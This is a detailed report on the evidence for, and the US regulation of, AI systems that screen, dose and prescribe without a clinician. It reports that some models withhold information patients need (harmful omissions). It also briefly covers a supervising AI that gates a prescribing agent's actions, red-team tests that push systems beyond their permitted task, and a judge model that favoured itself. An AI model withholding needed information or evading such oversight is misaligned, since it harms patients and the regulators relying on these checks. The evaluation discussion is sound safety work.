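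In the evidence review for NICE, DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer was about 96% and its specificity was about 65%. If 100 of every 1,000 people referred had skin cancer, DERM would miss about 4 of them and clear about 585 of the 900 without it, so it could remove more than half of the dermatologists' queue.

The type of cancer the system misses matters more than the number. A slow-growing basal cell cancer will usually still be treatable when the patient comes back, but a melanoma may have spread. Unlike someone with diabetes, a discharged patient has no test booked for next year, so the safety of the service depends partly on clear advice to return if the lesion changes.

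These misses are also hard to count. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks benign, so a missed cancer is found only if a dermatologist checks the picture or the patient returns. Much of the evidence comes from the company's own services, and few of the patients had dark skin. Lesions outside DERM's scope, such as those under a nail or hidden by hair or a tattoo, go to a dermatologist.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

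Automated insulin dosing is the longest-running case of software that changes a treatment by itself. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. The FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. A clinician prescribes the system and reviews the results at appointments, but nobody approves each dose. Dosing still depends partly on the patient, because most users tell the pump when they eat.

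The trial evidence for automated insulin delivery is stronger than for any of the imaging tools because the trials measured patients' health. In the main trial of Tandem's Control-IQ, published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the automated system or to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Over six months, the automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59%, leaving a difference of more than two and a half hours a day between the groups.

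The iLet pump leaves less for people to decide, since it starts from the patient's body weight and works out the doses from there. In a 13-week trial published in 2022, users' average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over several months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, while it stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe low-glucose episodes were more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 per 100 person-years against 10.8 with usual care, but the difference could have been chance. A larger study would be needed to find out, which matters because an insulin overdose can kill within hours.

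Insulin dosing suits automation because a glucose sensor soon measures the effect of each dose, so the system can correct the next one. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump typically sounds an alert and goes back to a preset rate. A service that renews blood-pressure tablets usually has no such feedback on the effect of each dose.

Recalls show how these systems fail in everyday use:

- In 2023 Insulet warned that its Omnipod 5 phone app could ignore a decimal point typed at the start of a dose, so that .5 units became 5.
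- In 2024 Tandem recalled an iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until it stopped giving insulin. The company had reports of 224 injuries.
- In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its Libre 3 glucose sensors gave falsely low readings. It had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. A pump that relied on such a reading would hold back insulin the patient needed.

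In all three cases the fault was in a phone app or a sensor, so the dosing algorithm could have worked as designed. Trials of a few hundred people are unlikely to find such faults. Tandem's recall covered about 86,000 users, with roughly one reported injury for every 380 of them. At that rate, the 112 people who used the automated system in the Control-IQ trial would probably have had no injuries.

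## Weighing the evidence on systems that talk to patients and prescribe

An eye-screening system gives one of a few answers about a photograph, and graders can check that answer against better pictures of the same eye. A system that treats a sore throat or renews a prescription has to collect its own information, one question at a time. Doctronic's system and Google's AMIE do this with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their mistakes are harder to find and count than those of an eye-screening system.

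### Why a conversation is harder to test than a photograph

Patients can describe the same problem in different ways, and the wording can change a model's answer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built 100 cases from questions doctors had sent to specialists. They made 1,000 variants by changing details the specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model they tested did worse on the variants.

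A language model can also give different answers to the same question on different days, so testers need to run each case several times, but many don't. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 standardised cases, but took only one answer per case from each of these models. That is enough to compare averages, but not to measure how often a model would give good advice to one patient and bad advice to another with an identical case.

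The system relies on the patient for information. If a woman does not mention that she is pregnant and the system does not ask, the transcript will look complete to anyone who reads it later. An early misunderstanding can also misdirect the whole interview. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) warns that a model that scores well on a fixed test may still fail badly when it has to keep track of long records or manage a case over many turns.

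Researchers also need a way to mark the answers, because two good doctors may treat the same patient differently. Many now use a second language model as a judge. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test in which such judges scored 0.042 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. AI judges do much better with a detailed checklist. When Wu and colleagues gave theirs a list of good and bad actions for each case, it agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

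### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care encounters

Doctronic's main published evidence is a study by its own staff, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 500 consecutive telehealth encounters from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors own equity in the company, including the co-founders Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz.

In each encounter, the AI interviewed the patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the same patient by video and wrote a second note. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the two notes.

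| Result | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|
| 81% (405 of 500) | The AI's first diagnosis was the same as the clinician's, or "clinically consistent" with it |
| 95.4% (477 of 500) | At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched |
| 99.2% (496 of 500) | The two treatment plans were compatible |

Each clinician received the AI's note before the visit, so their conclusions were not independent of the AI's. In the published examples, the clinicians often wrote "See intake" in their own notes where the patient's history would normally go. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician who starts from the AI's account is more likely to agree with it.

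The definitions of agreement were also loose. GPT-4 was instructed to treat "leg swelling" as consistent with "deep vein thrombosis", a potentially fatal blood clot. Two plans counted as agreeing if one contained everything in the other plus extra steps, so an AI that listed treatments for four possible diseases could agree with almost any clinician's plan.

In one published pair of notes, for example, GPT-4 scored the AI's and the clinician's plans as agreeing, although they differed on whether to prescribe before a test. The patient was a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat and an upset stomach. The AI's first diagnosis was a viral infection, and it listed strep throat third, with amoxicillin if a test confirmed it. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had strep, which the AI's note did not mention, and decided to treat the patient for strep without waiting for a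 test. A doctor can use a list of possibilities, but an autonomous prescriber has to decide whether to send amoxicillin to the pharmacy.

GPT-4 also seems to have made the opposite mistake. It scored the plans in two notes on a man with trouble swallowing as disagreeing, although both recommended an endoscopy and continued use of acid-reducing medicine.

One physician, who could tell which notes came from the AI, then reviewed the 97 pairs that the paper counts as having different top diagnoses. In 36 pairs the diagnoses were actually the same, which would raise the match rate from 81% to about 88%. In the other 61, the physician preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, and could not choose in 17. Some of these preferences look well founded. When a woman developed flank pain a week after antibiotics for a urinary infection, the clinician suggested ibuprofen and waiting, while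 the AI recommended tests for kidney stones and a kidney infection. But the physician did not review the pairs that GPT-4 had scored as matches, so the study does not show how many of those were scored wrongly.

Even a perfect judge would have measured only agreement with one clinician, who could have made the same mistake as the AI. Nobody followed the patients to find out who was right, and Hayat and colleagues write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic's web page *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) nevertheless gives the 81% figure as "primary diagnosis accuracy".

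The study also found no hallucinated diagnoses or treatments, meaning ones the transcript did not support. With 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. This check would not reveal questions the AI should have asked but didn't.

A study at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles shows how much an agreement rate depends on its definition. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 virtual urgent-care visits. The AI, made by K Health, combined an older kind of machine learning with fixed rules and made recommendations only when its confidence was high enough. It agreed with the physician in 56.8% of visits, according to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Yet reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'.

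So a system can often disagree with doctors and still give good advice. HCPLive reports that these reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and some of the researchers had ties to K Health. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines. Physicians were better at adapting to new information during the visit, the skill a scripted interview is most likely to lack.

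Doctronic's 500 encounters provide little evidence of how well it handles renewals in Utah. The median patient was 39, and the most common problems were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis, which usually clear up whatever the doctor does. Renewing a prescription requires judging whether a long-term drug still suits the patient. Agreement rates from the Utah pilot are more direct evidence of how well Doctronic does this, though they have the same basic weakness.

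Outside testers have found weaknesses in Doctronic's system by deliberately misusing it. A study of routine visits would not detect these weaknesses, because ordinary patients don't try to trick the software.

### Real patients with a doctor watching

The most careful study with real patients is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). It tested AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent but non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

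A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked. Across 100 completed chats, nobody had to stop one, though the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be about 3 in 100.

The supervisors did speak up in some chats. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number that they corrected or added to at as many as six. Brodeur and colleagues describe three:

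- A supervisor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency.
- Another told a patient when to seek emergency care.
- A third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

In autonomous care, nobody would have made those additions. At a rate of three to six per hundred, 10,000 unsupervised chats would include 300 to 600 that a doctor would have wanted to correct or add to. Most of those chats would probably do no harm, but a patient who isn't told when to go to hospital may stay at home too long.

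For the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, three internists determined the final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included it in 88 cases (90%), and the first diagnosis listed was correct in 55 (56%). The list is good preparation for a doctor who can examine the patient and order tests, but its first item would be a weak basis for treating every patient. The 90% may also be slightly too high, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis and the doctor who made it had usually had access to AMIE's suggestions.

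Other physicians compared AMIE's treatment plans with the doctors' plans without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine patients and read their records. An autonomous service may be unable to do either, so its plans could also be less practical and poorer value.

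AMIE's confidence rose as each chat went on but was not associated with whether its diagnosis was right. If a service's AI behaved the same way, escalating cases to a clinician only when the AI was unsure would miss many of the errors. Named triggers for escalation, such as chest pain or pregnancy, apply regardless of the AI's confidence, but only if the patient mentions them.

The study left out many of the patients who would be hardest for an autonomous service to handle. It excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, needed emergency care or did not have English as their main language. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. The 100 who finished a chat accounted for about 7% of the clinic's urgent visits in those months. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study did not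 test whether AMIE would send a patient there when necessary.

Google and the telehealth company Included Health are running a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, which Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described as still ongoing in August 2026. A randomised study would show whether patients do better or worse with the AI, which the Boston study could not show because it had no comparison group.

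### Patient actors and written cases

Researchers have tested newer systems mostly on actors playing patients or on invented cases. Actors can present the same case to every doctor and every AI, even a case of dangerous disease, without putting anyone at risk.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tested a version of AMIE built on Gemini, which managed 100 simulated patients over several visits. Specialists judged its reasoning about treatment to be no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians. This test resembles prescribing for chronic disease more than a single urgent visit does, because the system had to revise its plan as the patient's condition changed.

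Video consultations are harder for AI. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (May 2026) reported on 120 telehealth encounters, 30 in each of four groups. Physicians equalled or beat the AI "co-clinician" in every area. They scored 84% for lists of possible diagnoses and 90% for treatment plans, against 73% and 82% for the AI. With so few encounters, gaps of that size could be partly due to chance. The AI lagged most in empathy, checking what patients had understood and taking a thorough history. By August, AMIE could also hold video consultations, and Google reported favourable ratings for its history-taking, diagnosis and treatment in a randomised study with actors. The two studies used different systems, so the improvement is hard to measure, but a poor result from a few months ago may already be out of date.

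A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct prescription. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) tested an "AI Doctor" and a basic version of GPT-5 on 254 synthetic cases:

| | GPT-5, basic version | AI Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87% | 91% |
| Correct treatment | 38% | 54% |
| Average exchanges with the patient | 0.7 | 11.9 |

GPT-5 usually answered straight after the patient's opening description. The system that asked more questions recommended better treatment, although the two systems differed in other ways too. Even that system matched the expected treatment only about half the time. Strict marking may explain part of this, since several treatments can be reasonable, but a regulator who saw only the 91% figure would have a misleading picture of a prescribing service.

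Actors are also easier to interview than real patients. They know their symptoms and usually give a relevant fact when asked, whereas a real patient may have forgotten the name of a tablet or be embarrassed to say how much she drinks. In the Boston study, real patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier work. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential, and patients who doubt that have a reason to tell it less.

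### Counting harmful advice and omissions

Exam scores are a poor measure of safety because a harmless mistake can lose as many marks as a fatal one. The NOHARM benchmark, by Wu and colleagues, measures the harm that could result from following a model's advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across its 100 cases, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action agreed.

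In the 2026 version, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. The study focused on 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. A regulator therefore needs results for the exact product patients will use, since a well-known model's reputation is weak evidence about a service built on it.

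More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. Omissions are harder to notice than harmful recommendations, so a reviewer who skims a sensible-looking plan may easily approve it. However, the marking was strict. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up.

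*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark with a preregistered analysis, supports the same conclusion. All six models scored worse for harmful omissions than for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice, where higher is worse. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may make it withhold information that a patient needs. Claude Opus, which assigned the scores, was also one of the tested models and had the lowest omission score, so its lead deserves some doubt.

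Wu and colleagues also assessed what would happen if nobody did anything, and found a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model's advice. This supports using AI where patients would otherwise get no care. But in these cases a doctor had already asked a specialist for help, so doing nothing was unusually risky. A patient who has a mild rash, or who can see a doctor next week, has less to lose by waiting.

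Having one AI check another could reduce the errors. Teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision. An AI check would cost far less than a physician's time, but it could not fill in a fact that the first AI failed to collect. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 on the same cases improved, but still scored below many AI systems working alone.

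NOHARM uses cases that doctors have already written up, but patients write differently. A physician-led evaluation cited in *No-Harm-Jury* found that 5% to 13% of chatbots' responses to real patient questions were unsafe.

### What happens when patients describe their own symptoms

An Oxford-led experiment compared how well language models handle medical questions on their own with how well people do when using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, according to Reuters. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever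 source they would normally use.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Some left out important symptoms, and some missed the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

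The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more knowledge and are better at questioning patients. The experiment also left people to lead the conversation, whereas AMIE and Doctronic's system take patients through questions in a planned order. That should bring out some of the symptoms people failed to mention, and AMIE's results in Boston suggest that it can. So the exact percentages probably don't apply to a well-designed service today, but the method is still useful. A company could give the facts of a case to a few hundred ordinary people, including some with low literacy or poor English, and count how often its system reached the right decision. That would test a renewal service much better than giving the model a tidy written summary.

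### Adjusting doses of insulin and blood-pressure drugs

Supporters expect AI to adjust the doses of long-term drugs (titration). This is well suited to trials because researchers can measure blood glucose or blood pressure without needing a judge to compare notes. Such trials provide good evidence for automated insulin pumps, but the pumps rely on a continuous glucose sensor. Trials of systems that advise or talk to patients are few and small.

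The most encouraging study is a Stanford trial that Nayak and colleagues published in 2023. They randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to ordinary care or to a voice assistant that asked for their glucose readings and told them how to change their insulin. Over eight weeks, half the assistant's users reached their best dose within 15 days, while most patients in ordinary care had not reached theirs by the end of the trial. The assistant followed a dosing protocol that clinicians had set for each patient, so it did little planning of its own. The trial was also too small to show how often such a system would cause dangerously low glucose.

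Another insulin system brought no benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of ABC4D, which learns from a patient's past meals and doses. Thirty-three people with type 1 diabetes used it for 12 weeks and an ordinary dose calculator for another 12. Their time in the target glucose range barely changed with either. They accepted 78.7% of the AI's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the calculator's. The system can't help much if patients reject its doses, but the trial cannot show whether they were right to reject them.

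For blood pressure, the evidence on autonomous prescribing is close to nil. *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension*, a 2025 review, says that fully autonomous drug-treatment systems "remain in development". The trials that exist tested something else:

- In a trial with 2,111 patients, software that advised clinicians slightly improved how closely their prescribing followed guidelines. Blood pressure was no better after 18 months.
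- In a randomised trial of 333 adults, described in *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, an AI coaching app lowered systolic pressure by 2 mmHg more than a simple tracking app did. That could easily be chance, and the app did not prescribe drugs.

*Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management* compared ChatGPT-4's suggestions with cardiologists' prescriptions for newly diagnosed patients. Blood pressure was better controlled after a month in patients for whom the two had agreed. But ChatGPT-4 did not influence anyone's treatment, and it may have agreed with the cardiologists more often on straightforward patients, who respond well to standard drugs. To test whether AI prescribing works, researchers would have to let the AI change some patients' doses and compare their blood pressure,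 falls and kidney function with those of patients whose doctors adjusted the doses.

### Patients whose treatment no clinician checks

All the main tests of conversational systems with real patients involved a clinician in some way. Brodeur and colleagues also describe three earlier services with looser supervision than theirs.

| System | What it did | Where a clinician came in |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, 500 encounters | Took a history, proposed diagnoses and treatment | Saw every patient afterwards |
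| K Health at Cedars-Sinai | Took a history, recommended treatment | Made the final decision at every visit |
| AMIE in Boston | Took a history, suggested diagnoses | Watched every chat, then another saw the patient |
| Mo, from Alan Health | Answered health questions | Rated each reply within 15 minutes |
| Therabot | Gave mental health support | Staff monitored replies and contacted patients if one was inappropriate |
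| Hippocratic AI | Handled low-risk tasks without diagnosing | Nurses took over when needed |

Mo and Therabot come closest to retrospective review, since a patient could read a reply before anyone checked it. Neither prescribed drugs. The symptom checker from Babylon Health, a British company, did work autonomously, and doctors raised concerns about missed diagnoses. It predated language models, so its record is weak evidence about current systems.

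Millions of people also ask chatbots for medical advice with no clinician involved. Almost a quarter of the patients in the Boston study had already used one for their own health. These conversations make up by far the largest share of unreviewed use, but hardly anybody records what people do next or whether they come to harm.

There is very little evidence on language models that treat real patients without review. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review from July, found that most studies of medical AI agents still relied on public datasets, old records, simulations or limited expert evaluation. The later phases of Utah's pilots could start to provide better evidence, but only if the state tracks what happens to patients after a renewal as well as whether reviewers agreed with it. A patient who bleeds on a blood thinner may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic,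 and neither the company nor the state would learn of the bleed unless somebody matched the pilot's records with hospital data.

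## Getting the system approved as a medical device

The FDA can demand evidence before a product reaches patients only if the product is a medical device. American law defines a device by what its maker intends it to do, so software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease counts. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that the company saw no need to submit it to the FDA. If the feature told users how much insulin to take, it would be a device.

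### Why removing the clinician changes the law that applies

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, explains the exemption. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or a sensor.
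2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The last two conditions depend on a clinician making the decision. A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction can be exempt, but a renewal system that runs the same check and then issues the prescription itself cannot, because no professional receives a recommendation or reviews the reasons for it. The FDA also states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from her meal, glucose reading and planned exercise.

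Doctronic could try to claim the exemption for Phase One of its Utah pilot, when a physician approves every renewal. It would have to show the physician which guidelines the AI had applied and which expected information was missing. Even then, the claim would be doubtful because the system also deals directly with the patient. The claim has no basis once renewals go to the pharmacy without a physician approving them first. Nolla's acne service could not qualify even if a dermatologist approved every prescription, because its AI analyses photographs of the patient's face.

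The exemption depends on what the maker intends and what the software shows, and much less on how carefully a clinician reads it. Software may be exempt even when a doctor approves hundreds of its recommendations without opening the explanations. Because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, the FDA refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, where the clinician has too little time to check the reasoning. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has never defined how urgent a decision must be to rule out the exemption.

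In its January guidance, the FDA relaxed one rule. It does not intend to enforce device law against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This may help a company whose software suggests one antibiotic to a doctor, but it does not cover software that prescribes the antibiotic without a doctor.

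### The De Novo route and the rules for eye screening

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors. Most Class II products need clearance, which a maker gets by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III products, such as heart valves, need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

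A new kind of device has no existing equivalent, so the law automatically puts it in Class III. Under the De Novo route, the maker can ask the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead. If the FDA chooses Class II, it sets special controls, which the device and every later device of the same type must meet.

IDx-DR, the first autonomous eye test, took this route in 2018. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) placed such software in Class II. The rule as published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, describes the software as a prescription device, so a clinician has to order the test. The special controls don't require a clinician to read the result.

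The right-hand column below suggests what each control might become for a system that renews prescriptions. The FDA has not written such a list.

| Special control for eye-screening software | Possible equivalent for a renewal system |
|---|---|
| **Software documentation**, based on an analysis of hazards. It must describe the algorithm, the minimum camera specifications, cybersecurity, and what happens when a component fails | Show what the system does if the pharmacy database is unavailable or returns the wrong patient |
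| **Clinical performance data**: sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use. The data must show how results vary with the operator and the camera | Measure unsafe renewals and wrongful refusals among real patients, including those who give vague or incomplete answers |
| **Training programme** on taking and processing good images | Instructions that help patients photograph a label and report their medicines |
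| **Human factors testing** of whether the training works | Tests with ordinary patients, including some with poor eyesight or limited English |
| **Change protocol** that identifies technical changes large enough to affect safety or effectiveness | The same, covering changes to the language model, the guidelines and the formulary |
| **Labelling** that gives instructions, performance results and details of the people tested. It must warn that the software gives only a screening diagnosis, does not look for other diseases, does not treat the disease, and that patients need follow-up care | Tell patients that a renewal is not a check-up, and which problems the system cannot detect |

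The special controls set no minimum accuracy. The FDA judged IDx-DR against targets set before its trial, and makers of later products have to persuade the agency that theirs are equivalent. The controls also don't require makers to find out whether flagged patients see an eye doctor, although nearly 30% of those at the New Orleans hospital did not. A regulator that copies these controls for AI prescribing should also require makers to track what happens to patients.

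### Getting permission for updates in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA decision before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That requirement is poorly suited to software that a company may want to improve every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA agree to certain changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes each change, sets the tests that the new version must pass and assesses the risks.

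For example, an eye-screening company might plan to support a second camera. The plan could require a test on 1,000 images from that camera and forbid the update if sensitivity falls by more than two percentage points. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. A plan cannot cover a change in the product's basic purpose, such as from renewing prescriptions to starting new drugs.

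The FDA accepted such plans from 2020, before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They work best when the device maker controls the change. If a company builds its service on another firm's language model, that firm may update the model without telling the company. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, recommends in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that companies negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

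### A language model with a fixed dosing rule

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks with people who take insulin and guides them through changes to their dose. The company bills it as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan that the patient's clinician has set.

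The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The agency took 85 days to decide and found it equivalent to an earlier insulin product, d-Nav. *K253281 UpDoc*, an entry in a private database of clearances, records that the FDA also authorised a change control plan.

This design could suit prescription renewals. A language model could ask the questions while fixed rules decided whether to renew, and testers could check the rules much more thoroughly than a model's judgement. But errors in the conversation can still cause harm. If the model records a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150, the algorithm will apply its rule to the wrong number.

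The FDA has also given some products breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers and priority review. It is meant for devices that may improve care for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. IDx-DR had this status before its authorisation. More recently, RecovryAI announced a designation for a chatbot that checks on patients recovering from joint surgery. A company can get the designation well before the FDA has reviewed its full evidence, so states and hospitals should not take it as assurance that the product works.

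### Testing AI as medicine tests doctors

The FDA opened a wider discussion on 18 August 2026 with a paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the agency asks how it should assess products that can receive almost any question and give almost any answer. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy and does not settle whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the ideas. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington expects several more steps before formal guidance.

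One idea is to rate each software function by how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm it would cause if it were wrong. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, and the FDA would expect more evidence for the stroke system. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the function's rating.

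The agency is also considering a competence test modelled on how doctors are trained and examined, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. Innolitics describes two stages. In the first, the company would run the finished product through a large set of test cases covering safety, clinical skill and performance across patient groups. The tests would include repeated runs, reworded questions and attempts to push the system outside its permitted task. Both missed and unnecessary escalations would count as errors, because sending every patient to the emergency department also does harm.

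The second stage would test the product in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, a company might use old patient records, run the system alongside ordinary care without using its answers, hire actors to play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA suggests comparing some answers with those of an expert panel or "a median clinician in practice". The median-clinician comparison is close to Paragon's test of the average clinician, and both require the regulator to choose which clinicians to count.

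These tests address several weaknesses in the evidence on conversational systems, such as inconsistent answers and scores for a language model that patients never use on its own. But a company could pass most of the tests without anyone tracking patients' health over time.

The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because trials can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. In a law firm's analysis, *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the FDA has endorsed a similar trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring might require new legal powers.

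Monitoring is a weak substitute when harm is rare and hard to observe. Suppose a system makes 100,000 renewals a month and a fault seriously injures one patient in 1,000, or about 100 people a month. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of the renewals, their sample would include about one of those patients, and her transcript might look normal. Substituting monitoring is more reasonable for acne creams than for blood thinners.

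### ADVOCATE, the federal attempt to build an autonomous heart-care agent

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), another part of the federal government, is paying companies to take an autonomous prescriber through FDA review. Its plan, set out in *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), is for an AI agent that looks after people with heart failure or a previous heart attack between appointments. A clinician would first prescribe the agent to the patient. The agent would then use health records and wearable devices, and would change some prescriptions by itself.

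A second AI would supervise the first. It would estimate the risk and uncertainty of each proposed action, then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. ARPA-H says the aim is to move beyond having clinicians approve the system's outputs before they take effect. To save clinicians time, the supervising AI must send them few cases, and to protect patients it must also catch mistakes that the first AI misses. Two systems trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes.

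Before large trials begin, the agent must perform no worse than cardiologists when tested on simulated patients. At least 95% of its actions must be appropriate, and its rate of serious errors must be below 3%. If that rate applied to each treatment decision, 10,000 decisions could include almost 300 serious errors before the supervising AI or a clinician caught any. The target is acceptable for entry to a closely monitored trial but far too loose for general use.

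Health systems would then randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care, and compare hospital admissions, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events. Nobody has run such a trial of a conversational system that prescribes without review. In September 2026, ARPA-H named Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to build competing heart-care agents, Stanford to build the supervisor, and Duke and Kaiser Permanente to test them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

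The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years. Teams building the patient-facing agent must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by around September 2028. ARPA-H estimates savings of $28 billion a year in heart failure alone, but the trials that could test this have not started.

### Utah's pilot and federal law

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force. Sara Gerke, a law professor, wrote about the pilot with Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh in the New England Journal of Medicine. In the University of Illinois' *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, she asks whether Doctronic's system is a device that needs FDA review and whether federal drug law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

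Doctronic argues that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This is a weak reason for avoiding device law, because the federal provision that keeps the FDA out of medical practice protects a practitioner's freedom to use legally marketed devices. It does not exempt a program just because the program does a doctor's job.

Federal documents also suggest that such systems need FDA review. The January guidance treats patient-facing recommendations as device functions. ARPA-H's plan describes "autonomously managing prescription orders" as meeting the FDA's definition of a device. The August discussion paper, which is about devices, uses autonomous antibiotic prescribing as an example. None of these is a ruling on Doctronic, and ARPA-H cannot make one, but they are hard to reconcile with the company's position. Eric Bressman, a physician and researcher at the University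 of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that Utah's use meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance.

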